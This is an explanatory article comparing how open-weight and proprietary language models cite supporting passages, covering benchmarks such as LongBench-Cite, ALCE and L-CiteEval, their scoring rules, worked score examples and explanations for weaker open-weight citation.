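# Open-weight and proprietary language models compared on citing evidence

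## How models cite evidence and how the citations are scored

In grounded attribution, a large language model answers a question from documents that a user supplies and cites the passage that supports each statement. Language models sometimes produce statements that their sources do not contain, and citations let a reader check the answer without going through all the documents again. Research on the subject grew quickly. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, covers 134 papers, 96 of them from 2024.

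Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and run it on their own machines. Many papers call these models "open-source". A proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, runs only through its developer's service. This difference in access does not by itself determine how well a model cites, but *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) compared three proprietary models with four open-weight ones and found that the open-weight models cited much worse. Such results depend on the exact task and the scoring rules, and some details of those rules can change the scores considerably.

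### The task

A model's context is the text it reads before it answers. Developers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a long-context model can take in a hundred thousand tokens or more.

Developers mostly get a model to cite by prompting or by fine-tuning. A prompt is the text of the request, and for citing it usually includes an example for the model to imitate, made up of a sample document, a question about it and an answer with the citations in place. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, by training it further on many examples of the wanted behaviour. Schreieder and colleagues found prompting in 78% of the papers they surveyed and training in 45%, so some papers use both.

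Zhang and colleagues define a task in which the model receives a long context D and a question q, and returns a response made up of statements s₁ to sₙ. Each statement sᵢ has a list Cᵢ of the snippets of D that it cites, which can contain several snippets or none. The model also decides where each statement begins and ends, and marks both points.

Their benchmark, LongBench-Cite, contains 1,000 questions in English and Chinese. Some concern a single document, some need several, and others ask for a summary of a government report. Fifty are queries from real use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused the English part in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* and report average context lengths of 4,600 to 17,500 words depending on the dataset, with single items of up to 63,000.

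In the benchmark's standard setting, the model sees one demonstration, reads the whole context, and writes the answer and its citations in a single pass. Some other systems search a collection first and show the model only the retrieved passages. Others use post-hoc citation, in which the model writes the answer and a separate step then adds the citations. Zhang and colleagues chose the single pass because it tests the model without help from a retrieval system. Besides answering, the model must therefore locate the evidence in the full text and write down its location in the notation the prompt prescribes.

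The notation depends on the unit of citation. For chunk-level citation, Zhang and colleagues split the context into numbered 128-token blocks, and the model cites a block by its number. For sentence-level citation, they number the sentences, and the model cites a span, such as `[6-8]` for sentences six to eight. A single sentence is also cited as a span, such as `[6-6]`.

One of their illustrations shows the same citation in both forms. The question is what legislation governs wastewater treatment in Canada, and one statement in the answer is that the Ontario Water Resources Act sets out legal requirements for managing environmental issues related to water. The citation is `[5]` at chunk level and `[22-23]` at sentence level. Block 5 contains only half of the support, because it introduces the Act but breaks off partway through the next sentence, just before the words about legal requirements.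 Sentences 22 and 23 contain all of it.

LongBench-Cite mainly uses sentence spans so that readers don't have to sift through irrelevant text. Most papers in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues use larger, less demanding units: 43% cite whole documents and 40% cite paragraphs, while 12% cite sentences. The size of the unit also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues had four open-weight models cite blocks of different sizes and compared statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citations usually scored best with blocks of four to eight sentences and worst with blocks of one or two, while the correctness of the answers barely changed.

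### Scoring an answer in LongBench-Cite

Zhang and colleagues first score answer correctness. They remove the citations and have a judge model, GPT-4o, rate the remaining text against the question and a reference answer. GPT-4o also makes every decision about the citations, and its decisions often but not always match those of human raters.

Citation recall measures how well the cited passages support the statements in an answer. If a statement has at least one citation, the scoring program joins all its cited snippets into one text, and the judge decides whether that text supports the statement fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Most answers also contain sentences, such as "In summary, ...", that cannot have a source and do not need one, so the judge applies a different rule to uncited statements. An uncited statement scores 1 if the judge decides that it opens the answer,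 makes a transition, or summarises or reasons from earlier parts of the answer, and 0 otherwise. The recall of the response is the average score of all its statements.

Citation precision is an average over citations. Each cited snippet scores 1 if it supports at least some key point of its statement and 0 if it is irrelevant. Citation F1 then combines the two measures as their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of them than an ordinary average would:

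F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

A model could still inflate its score by citing the entire document as one long span after every statement. Each statement would then have whatever support the document offers, and each citation would count as relevant. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report citation length, the average number of tokens in the cited snippets. Shorter citations leave the reader less to read when checking a statement. Two models with the same F1 can differ widely in citation length.

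The last measure, the correctness ratio, shows how citing affects an answer's correctness. Zhang and colleagues run each model a second time with only the context and the question, without asking for citations. They then divide the correctness score with citations by the score without them. A model that scores 60 with citations and 75 without them has a ratio of 80%, meaning its score is a fifth lower when it is asked to cite.

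Take an answer of five statements with four citations between them:

| Statement | What it cites | Recall score | Precision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A line that introduces the answer | Nothing, and it needs no source | 1 | – |
| 2. A factual claim | One snippet, which supports part of it | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3. A factual claim | One snippet, which is irrelevant | 0 | 0 |
| 4. A factual claim | One snippet, which supports all of it | 1 | 1 |
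| 5. A factual claim | One snippet, which supports all of it | 1 | 1 |

The recall scores add up to 3.5, so recall is 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.70. Three of the four citations are relevant, so precision is 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.70 × 0.75 ÷ 1.45, or about 0.72.

If the model had left statement 3 of this answer uncited, recall would have stayed at 0.70, but precision would have risen to 1 and F1 to about 0.82, so a wrong citation lowers F1 more than a missing one. If the model had instead added five more linking sentences, each would have earned a full point and recall would have risen to 0.85, although the evidence would have been no better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and suggest leaving such sentences out of the calculation.

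F1 is calculated for each response, and the published tables report its average over many responses, so a reader cannot work it out from the average recall and precision. On the fifty real-use queries, for example, GPT-4o had an average recall of 46.7 and an average precision of 53.5, on a scale of 0 to 100. Combining those two averages would give an F1 of 49.9, but the table reports 46.7.

### Where the measures came from

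Citation scoring is based on a test that *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The paper's example is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The passage does not mention his age, but a reader would accept that according to the passage he was 25 when the album came out, because the arithmetic is simple. The sentence "He was 25 years old" would fail on its own, because a reader cannot test it without knowing who "he" is and which moment it refers to.

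By design, the test checks only whether the cited source supports a statement, so a false statement passes if the source contains the same falsehood. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures. A high citation score therefore shows that a reader can trace an answer to its source, but not that the answer is true.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, April 2023) based its measures of citation recall and precision on this test. Human annotators audited four commercial search engines that write answers with citations, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, on 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The annotators also tended to find responses with less accurate citations more helpful, an early sign that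 answer quality is a poor guide to citation quality.

Liu and colleagues measure precision as well as recall because a response that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall. Some citations support only part of a sentence. For example, a sentence might state that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Liu and colleagues count both citations as good because the two pages together support the whole sentence, even though neither does alone.

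Human annotation is slow, expensive and hard for other researchers to repeat. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark to score citations automatically. Systems tested on ALCE retrieve 100-word passages from a large collection and answer from them, citing at most three passages per statement. ALCE replaces the human annotator with an entailment model, a smaller language model that outputs 1 if one text implies another and 0 if it does not.

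ALCE's rules are stricter than Zhang and colleagues' later rules. A statement has a recall of 1 if its cited passages together imply it and 0 otherwise, so partially supported statements and uncited linking sentences both score 0. For precision, Gao and colleagues use a leave-one-out test. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the remaining citations support the statement without it. A citation also scores 0 if its statement has a recall of 0. The two cycling pages pass because removing either one leaves the statement without full support.

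Under these rules, the answer in the table above would get an F1 of about 0.44, compared with 0.72 in LongBench-Cite. Only statements 4 and 5 would score, for a recall of 0.40, and the citations for statements 2 and 3 would earn no credit, for a precision of 0.50. Models can therefore be compared safely only on scores from the same benchmark. Even then, the rules can favour one style of answering, since a model that writes many linking sentences loses points in ALCE and gains them in LongBench-Cite.

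Researchers still use both variants. *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark for models that read long mixtures of text and images, keeps the leave-one-out test. *MAVIS* (2025), which also covers images, uses the scale of 1, 0.5 and 0 and extends it to precision. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics across the 134 papers they reviewed, but only two frameworks recurred, one of which was ALCE. ALCE's entailment-based recall and precision each appeared in 33 studies.

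### Support and cause

All these measures test whether a cited passage supports a statement, not whether the passage caused the model to write it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls support "corroborative" and cause "contributive". Corroboration depends only on the texts, so a passage that supports a sentence would support it whichever model wrote it. This makes corroboration convenient for comparing open-weight and proprietary models, because a scorer needs only the response and the documents.

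*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) uses a simple example to illustrate the difference between correct and faithful citations. A model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output and the score are the same in both cases. The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

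Gao and colleagues tested how well a model can answer from memory. On one of ALCE's sets of Wikipedia questions, ChatGPT answered without seeing any passages, and a retrieval program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. Correctness was 38.3, compared with 40.4 when ChatGPT read five passages first. Citation recall differed much more, at 26.7 compared with 73.6, because the passages found afterwards often failed to support what ChatGPT had written. If the program had found better passages, recall would have risen even though ChatGPT still hadn't used them to write its answers.

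Testing whether a passage caused a response requires running the model again. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes parts of the context and measures how far the probability of the original response falls. If a sentence led to the response, removing it should make that response much less likely. The method also finds passages that no support-based measure could identify. When a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, nothing in the context supports the statement, but removing the misread sentence would still change the output.

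A citation can be well supported even if the model never used the passage it points to, and recall, precision and F1 do not detect this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) estimates that roughly one in seven citations are unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

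## The 2024 finding: similar answers, weaker citations

In September and October 2024, two research groups published benchmarks that scored open-weight and proprietary models on the same long documents. Both groups reported that open-weight models answered about as well as proprietary ones but cited much worse. Their tables support the claim about citations for nearly every open-weight model, but the claim about answers is true for some models and tasks and plainly wrong for others.

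### Earlier signs

The pattern had already appeared with shorter texts. When Gao and colleagues ran ALCE in 2023, the best open-weight model they tested was Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. On ambiguous factual questions, with five Wikipedia passages supplied for each, it scored 41.5 for correctness, compared with 40.4 for ChatGPT and 41.3 for GPT-4. Its citation recall was 62.9, compared with 73.6 for ChatGPT and 68.5 for GPT-4.

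The 13B version of the same model was far worse at citing evidence. On "how" and "why" questions from the forum Reddit, it scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on correctness (13.4 to 12.0), but its citation recall was 17.3, compared with 51.1 for ChatGPT.

In *WebCiteS* (March 2024), Deng, Wang and colleagues had models summarise Chinese web search results, giving them five short snippets per query and one demonstration in the prompt. They scored content by splitting each summary into single claims and comparing these with the claims in a summary edited by human annotators. ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored 54.9 and 54.2 on content, and four open-weight models scored between 42.5 and 49.3. On citation F1, using the researchers' own definition, the two proprietary models scored 67.8 and 71.8, and the open-weight models scored between 8.4 and 54.1.

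Ordinary citation recall doesn't distinguish between a sentence that none of the supplied snippets support and one that they do support but for which the model cited something else. Deng and colleagues counted these separately. The snippets supported 73% to 85% of the sentences that the open-weight models wrote, close to the 81% for GPT-4 and 85% for ChatGPT. But for ChatGLM2-6B, the weakest at citing, the snippets supported 73.4% of sentences, while the model's citations supported only 9.8%.

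### LongBench-Cite

Zhang and colleagues tested three proprietary models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and GLM-4 from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company where some of the benchmark's authors worked. The four open-weight models were Mistral-Large, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and GLM-4-9B, a small model related to GLM-4. All seven cited sentence spans in the benchmark's standard setting.

The scores below are equally weighted averages over five groups of questions. LongBench-Chat contains the fifty queries from real use. MultiFieldQA questions are about single documents, while answering those in HotpotQA and DuReader requires several. GovReport consists of requests to summarize government reports.

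| Model | Access | Correctness, not asked to cite | Correctness, asked to cite | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Proprietary | 78.3 | 77.6 | 67.2 | 132 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 78.2 | 69.4 | 65.6 | 220 |
| GLM-4 | Proprietary | 77.2 | 73.7 | 65.4 | 169 |
| Mistral-Large | Open-weight | 76.4 | 73.6 | 51.5 | 132 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Open-weight | 65.5 | 62.0 | 40.4 | 174 |
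| GLM-4-9B | Open-weight | 70.8 | 62.3 | 27.2 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-weight | 60.2 | 52.1 | 19.7 | 100 |

When asked to cite, the open-weight models averaged 62.5 for correctness, compared with 73.6 for the proprietary models. Their citation F1 averaged 34.7, compared with 66.1 for the proprietary models. The open-weight models therefore reached about 85% of the proprietary models' correctness score but only a little over half of their citation score.

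Longer citations make it easier to get a high F1, so some of GPT-4o's lead over the small models may come from its long citations. Length can't explain the whole gap, because Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral-Large cited passages of the same average length but scored 16 points apart.

Nearly every model answered somewhat worse when it had to cite, but the open-weight models did not lose more correctness than the proprietary ones. GPT-4o (proprietary) and GLM-4-9B (open-weight) each kept 88% of their correctness, while Llama-3.1-70B (open-weight) and GLM-4 (proprietary) each kept 95%.

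The GovReport summaries show the sharpest contrast:

| Model | Correctness, not asked to cite | Correctness, asked to cite | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.3 | 46.0 | 79.8 |
| GLM-4 | 65.9 | 59.4 | 87.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 61.6 | 59.3 | 6.3 |

GLM-4-9B beat GPT-4o by 13 points on correctness but lost by more than 73 on citations. Much of its lead on correctness came from a drop in GPT-4o's score, which fell by a quarter when the model had to cite. Without citations, the two were level. GLM-4 is a better comparison because it comes from the same developer as GLM-4-9B and their summaries scored almost the same on correctness, at 59.4 and 59.3. On citations, GLM-4 scored 87.1 and GLM-4-9B scored 6.3.

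### Whether the answers matched

In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the open-weight models' correctness was close to that of the proprietary models. They removed this remark from the version published in 2025, although the results were the same.

Mistral-Large answered about as well as the proprietary models but had weaker citations overall. Its answers scored 73.6 when it had to cite, above GPT-4o and level with GLM-4, and were within two points of all three proprietary models when it didn't. On MultiFieldQA, its citation F1 of 73.8 was higher than Claude's and GLM-4's. Most of its citation deficit came from LongBench-Chat, where it answered slightly better than GPT-4o (63.8 to 61.6) but had a citation F1 of 19.0 to GPT-4o's 46.7.

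GLM-4-9B's average was 7 points below GPT-4o's and 15 below Claude's, so calling it close to them is generous. It came within about a point of GPT-4o on LongBench-Chat but scored 49.3 to GPT-4o's 81.0 on DuReader.

DuReader also distorts the result for Llama-3.1-70B. The dataset is in Chinese, which may explain why the model scored only 43.3 on it when citing and 42.5 when not. Over the other four groups, its correctness averages 66.7, less than a point from GPT-4o's, but its citation F1 is 41.6 against GPT-4o's 65.1. GPT-4o's correctness is easy to match here, though, because it fell by almost 9 points when the model had to cite, while Claude's fell by less than one.

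Llama-3.1-8B did not match any proprietary model on correctness. It scored 17 points below GPT-4o when citing and 18 points below without citations, and leaving out DuReader only halves the 17-point gap. It had the worst answers and the worst citations of the seven models, so it is poor evidence that a model can answer well and cite badly. Mistral-Large and the GovReport summaries are much better evidence.

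GPT-4o also judged correctness, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour its own answers. Even with any such bias, it did not score higher than the other two proprietary models.

### How Zhang and colleagues explained the gap

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations, which the 2025 version divides by model size. Small models have "poor instruction-following ability" and often write citations that break the prescribed format. Larger open-weight models have "weak evidence-searching ability" and still often cite irrelevant sentences.

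Citation F1 cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since it falls in either case. The precision scores are consistent with the second. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-70B had a precision of 37.3 and Mistral-Large 40.9, compared with 50.1 to 65.8 for the proprietary models. The GovReport result is harder to interpret. GLM-4-9B had a citation recall of 5.7, so almost none of its statements had a working citation that supported them, but it could have scored this low by citing the wrong sentences, garbling the notation or leaving the citations out.

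Zhang and colleagues were not satisfied with the proprietary models either. GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens, or about six sentences, which is coarser than the 128-token blocks that sentence-level citation was supposed to improve on. None of the three proprietary models had a citation recall above 52 on LongBench-Chat, and their F1 scores on HotpotQA ranged from 44.4 to 53.4. Zhang and colleagues then trained two small open-weight models to cite, and both had a higher citation F1 than GPT-4o.

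### L-CiteEval

A month later, *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven models on eleven tasks, with 2,080 test items and contexts of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. The researchers took most items from existing tests with shorter contexts and padded them with other text, excluding text that shared too many names with the original. Every model received the same instructions and one demonstration per task, and had to cite numbered chunks of the context.

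They score citations much as ALCE does, with an entailment model and the leave-one-out test, so their figures cannot be compared with those from LongBench-Cite. The first table gives citation F1. In the "needle" task, the model must find one piece of information planted in a long text. In Counting Stars, it must collect several pieces scattered through the text.

| Model | Single document | Several documents | Dialogue | Summaries | Needle | Counting Stars |
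|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 56.1 | 56.8 | 41.6 | 76.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.4 | 58.6 | 51.5 | 43.5 | 66.0 | 73.2 |
| o1-mini | 31.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 24.8 | 26.3 | 38.5 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.1 | 50.7 | 53.2 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
| ChatQA-2-70B | 21.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 20.9 | 38.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2-57B | 3.8 | 13.6 | 21.6 | 3.2 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
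| Mistral-NeMo (12B) | 3.8 | 15.9 | 23.5 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 28.1 | 45.1 | 53.6 | 31.9 | 47.8 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.6 | 41.6 | 53.5 | 20.8 | 34.7 | 19.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 19.1 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 2.0 |

GPT-4o cited better than every open-weight model on every kind of task. Its lead was small on dialogue, where three open-weight models scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Counting Stars, its lead was very large over every open-weight model except Llama-3.1-70B.

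The second table gives the answer scores. For questions on documents and dialogue, the score is recall, which here means how much of the reference answer appears in the response. For summaries it is ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording the response shares with a reference summary. The needle task uses a similar measure, and Counting Stars uses accuracy.

| Model | Single document | Several documents | Dialogue | Summaries | Needle | Counting Stars |
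|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 87.4 | 65.4 | 20.2 | 89.2 | 91.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0 | 80.8 | 57.8 | 22.1 | 88.3 | 69.7 |
| o1-mini | 66.4 | 64.3 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.1 | 76.4 | 62.9 | 22.3 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| ChatQA-2-70B | 61.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 22.1 | 70.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2-57B | 61.7 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 23.0 | 91.3 | 63.6 |
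| Mistral-NeMo (12B) | 59.7 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 20.8 | 87.9 | 18.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 67.3 | 78.0 | 51.3 | 21.4 | 90.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 20.9 | 85.1 | 33.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 62.3 | 64.5 | 52.8 | 19.5 | 73.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3 | 52.4 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 84.5 | 26.8 |

The published version of *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) still describes "minor differences" between the two groups' answers, but also reports that the proprietary models were significantly ahead on recall. The table supports the recall finding. On questions that need several documents, GPT-4o's recall was 87.4, while the open-weight models' recall ranged from 52.4 to 78.0. On Counting Stars, the open-weight models ranged from 18 to 89.

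The result was the opposite for precision, which falls when a response contains much besides the answer. ChatQA-2-70B scored 35.0 on the same multi-document questions and GPT-4o only 10.3, because the proprietary models wrote long explanations around their answers. Whether the answers look similar depends partly on which measure is used.

All eleven models' summaries scored between 19 and 23 on ROUGE-L, with a 3B model scoring higher than GPT-4o. The similarity in scores may be due more to the metric than to the summaries. Gao and colleagues had avoided ROUGE when they scored long answers for ALCE because it reflects correctness poorly.

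The needle task has the best examples of models with similar answer scores but very different citation scores. Qwen2-57B had the highest answer score of all eleven models, 91.3, but a citation F1 of only 15.4. GPT-4o scored 89.2 for answers and 76.4 for citations. Mistral-NeMo and Qwen2.5-3B answered nearly as well as GPT-4o but had citation scores of about 12.

Tang and colleagues conclude that open-weight models tend to answer from what they learned in training rather than from the context. That fits poorly with the needle task, where the answer is in one planted passage. A model that gives the answer has very probably read that passage, unless the test was in its training data. Qwen2-57B also averaged slightly more than one citation per answer, but it usually cited the wrong chunk.

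### Results that do not follow size or access

Larger open-weight models did not reliably cite better than smaller ones. GLM-4-9B had a higher citation F1 than Llama-3.1-70B on four of the six kinds of task, although two of these leads were about a point or less. One of them, on the needle task, was reversed in the published version, where Tang and colleagues' revised scores put Llama-3.1-70B ahead by 54.2 to 47.2. Llama-3.1-8B equalled the 70B model on dialogue and trailed it by 3 to 45 points on the other tasks.

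Qwen2-57B is the oddest case. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 14 billion of its 57 billion parameters for each token. Its citation F1 averaged 10.3 over the six columns, lower than that of every other open-weight model except Qwen2.5-3B. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of active parameters, but Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B have fewer parameters in total and averaged 32.1 and 37.1. Long contexts don't explain the low score either, since the model cited almost as badly on most tasks when the context was under 8,000 tokens.

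The exception among the proprietary models is o1-mini. OpenAI built it for step-by-step reasoning, and it does very well on mathematics and programming tests. It cited worse than Llama-3.1-70B on every kind of task except single-document questions. Its answers were often poor too. On the needle task, it scored 55.0, the lowest of the eleven models and almost 30 points below the 3B model.

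## First explanation: open models do not follow the citation format

A model can find the right passage, answer correctly from it and still score close to zero for citations, because a scoring program counts only the markers it can parse. If open-weight models fail for this reason, the first of Zhang and colleagues' two explanations is right, and the gap in citation scores exaggerates how badly these models use evidence. The paper's result tables list recall, precision and citation length but not the number of malformed citations, so support for this explanation comes from the difficulty of the notation and from later studies that examined the markers.

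### What a model has to write

In the standard setting of LongBench-Cite, the model has to do all of the following while it writes its answer:

1. divide the answer into statements according to their meaning;
2. put one marker at the start of each statement and another at the end;
3. cite a span of sentences for each claim that needs a source;
4. copy the sentence numbers exactly, from a context that can contain more than a thousand sentences;
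5. leave linking sentences without numbers.

Ordinary question answering requires none of this, and the model has to do it repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues checked 150 answers by hand and found an average of seven statements and six citations in each. They blame both weak instruction-following and weak in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a pattern from an example in the prompt.

There is little evidence that open-weight models are worse at following instructions in general. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 models on 600 business queries, with documents to answer from and rules about format, tone and scope. The only open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, broke the rules 1,061 times, compared with 660 times for GPT-5 and 1,121 for GPT-4o. One open-weight model is too few to support a general conclusion, and the study did not score citations.

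### How unreadable markers change the scores

The earlier answer of five statements had a citation F1 of 0.72. The model could cite the same sentences but write "(sentences 22 to 23)" where the program expects `[22-23]`. The table shows the effect of this mistake when it occurs only in statement 5 and when it occurs in all four citations.

| | All markers readable | Marker in statement 5 unreadable | All markers unreadable |
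|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Citation precision | 0.75 | 0.67 | No citations to average |
| Citation F1 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

Answer correctness stays the same in all three cases because the judge rates the text without its citations, apart from any leftover brackets. The model also found the same evidence each time. The recall of 0.20 in the last column comes from the introductory line, which needs no source.

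The F1 of 0 depends on the precision assigned to an answer with no readable citations, since there is nothing to average. The table uses 0. If the program used 1 instead, on the grounds that the answer cites nothing irrelevant, F1 would be 0.33. Under ALCE's rules, F1 would be 0 either way, because every uncited statement has a recall of 0.

GLM-4-9B's summaries of government reports had the lowest citation scores in LongBench-Cite, with an average precision of 8.2 out of 100. Whether format errors could explain this average depends on how the program scores summaries without readable citations. If it gives them 0, widespread format failure could produce such an average. If it gives them the maximum or leaves them out, almost all the readable citations must have been wrong, and the format would explain little. Scattered format errors could not produce this average under any of these rules,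 since precision considers only the citations that the program can read.

Zhang and colleagues also treat a statement without any citation as a sign that the model found no evidence. This may understate format failure, because a model that finds the evidence but omits the marker produces the same output.

Scoring programs accept different citation formats. *CiteEval* (2025), another method for evaluating citations, recognises only a single whole number in square brackets and discards any number that matches none of the ten retrieved passages. It would therefore miss `[3, 5]` and `[3-5]`, which a person would understand. It also deletes a model's written reasoning before looking for citations, so a source named only there is not counted.

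### Reasoning about sources without citing them

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) took 256 logged questions from Yuanbao, Tencent's assistant. They gave other models the same questions and search results and had them write only the final answer. Yuanbao's own answers all contained citations in the form `[citation:N]`, with an average of 6.48 per answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, wrote fluent answers that visibly drew on the same documents, but only 12 of the 256 contained any citation.

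Qwen3-4B also has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Zhao and colleagues examined the 256 reasoning traces from this mode. In 133 of them the model referred to documents by number, and in 171 it discussed marking where information came from. In 74 it wrote that it would cite sources, but only eight of those were followed by an answer with a citation marker.

These traces are the best evidence for the format explanation, because the model refers to sources in its reasoning before it fails to follow the citation format. Zhao and colleagues counted references to documents but did not report whether those documents supported the answer, so the traces do not show that the model had found the right ones.

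Zhao and colleagues also do not print the prompt that Qwen3-4B received. The 171 traces suggest that the prompt included some request for sources. Without the wording, it is unclear whether Qwen3-4B failed to follow a plain instruction or was never given an example of the marker. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of training on citation syntax.

More attempts helped, but not much. On a single attempt, the model included a citation in 4.6% of answers without thinking and 5.5% with it. With eight attempts per question, it produced at least one answer with a citation for 12.5% of questions without thinking and 25.4% with it. If every attempt had been equally and independently likely to succeed, these figures would have been about 31% and 36%. They were lower because the successes clustered on certain questions, while for most questions the marker never appeared. Thinking barely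 changed the single-attempt rate but doubled the rate over eight attempts, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they write that it did not help citation at all.

They conclude that a larger model solves the problem but longer reasoning does not. Qwen3-8B, with twice as many parameters, did cite far more often. On 512 questions from the same service, it cited an existing, relevant document for a core claim in 326 answers (64%).

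Larger open models do not always do better, however. On the original 256 questions, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning, failed one of the first three checks in 84% of its answers, compared with 70% for Qwen3-8B. Those checks also cover the number and independence of the sources, so some of these failures had nothing to do with format.

Most open-weight models can write the citation markers when the task is easy, which is a serious objection to blaming the format alone. On the CITECONTROL benchmark, with three demonstrations in the prompt and short documents, most open-weight models of 3 billion parameters or more cite single-source answers almost perfectly. If they fail to follow the format in LongBench-Cite, the more likely causes are its single demonstration, long context and several citations per answer.

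Nor did every model with poor citation scores break the format: Qwen2-57B's citations on L-CiteEval's needle task were readable but mostly wrong.

### Time spans in audio and video

Models that take video and audio cite a time span instead of a sentence number, which gives them another notation to get wrong. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of Google's proprietary Gemini models and five open-weight models on a hundred questions from each of two video collections, WorldSense and Video-MMMU. WorldSense mainly tests recognition of what happens on screen and in the soundtrack, while Video-MMMU has questions about instructional videos that need more reasoning. Each citation had to name the medium and the time, as in "audio, 0:42-0:46".

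Wan and colleagues report that the open-weight Qwen3-Omni-Thinking had trouble writing valid timestamps. On Video-MMMU it answered 51% of questions correctly when it had to cite, but its citation score was 4.8 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for Gemini-3-Flash. When it added the citations in a separate step, the score rose only to 12.8, so the model had problems beyond its timestamps.

Two of their measures help separate missing citations from wrong ones. Coverage is the share of checkable sentences that have at least one citation. Attribution is the F1 of the citations on those sentences. The averages below give each model equal weight.

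| | Coverage, citing while answering | Attribution, citing while answering | Coverage, citing afterwards | Attribution, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WorldSense** | | | | |
| Proprietary (3 models) | 85.1 | 65.6 | 96.5 | 66.9 |
| Open-weight (5 models) | 49.4 | 53.6 | 88.6 | 54.6 |
| **Video-MMMU** | | | | |
| Proprietary (3 models) | 71.5 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 45.3 |
| Open-weight (5 models) | 41.4 | 21.2 | 77.1 | 25.2 |

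On WorldSense, the open-weight models left about half of their checkable sentences uncited when they wrote answers and citations in one step. The citations they gave were only 12 points worse than those of the proprietary models. Citing in a separate step raised their coverage to almost 89% and hardly changed attribution. Most of the gap on WorldSense therefore came from missing citations, which the models could add after finishing the answer.

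The open-weight Qwen3-VL-Instruct gained the most. Its overall citation score on WorldSense, which multiplies coverage by attribution, rose from 25.5 to 69.4, about the same as the best proprietary score of 69.2. But this model cannot process sound and answered only half the questions correctly. Wan and colleagues warn that such models often cite the correct moment for visual details that have little to do with the question.

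The citation format explains much less on Video-MMMU. When the models added citations afterwards, both groups cited evidence for about 77% of checkable sentences, but most of the open-weight models' citations were wrong. Their attribution score was 25.2, compared with 45.3 for the proprietary models.

Some correctly formatted citations refer to evidence the model never received. Wan and colleagues checked 586 citations from Qwen3-VL-Thinking's Video-MMMU answers and found that 185 referred to the soundtrack, although the model has no audio input.

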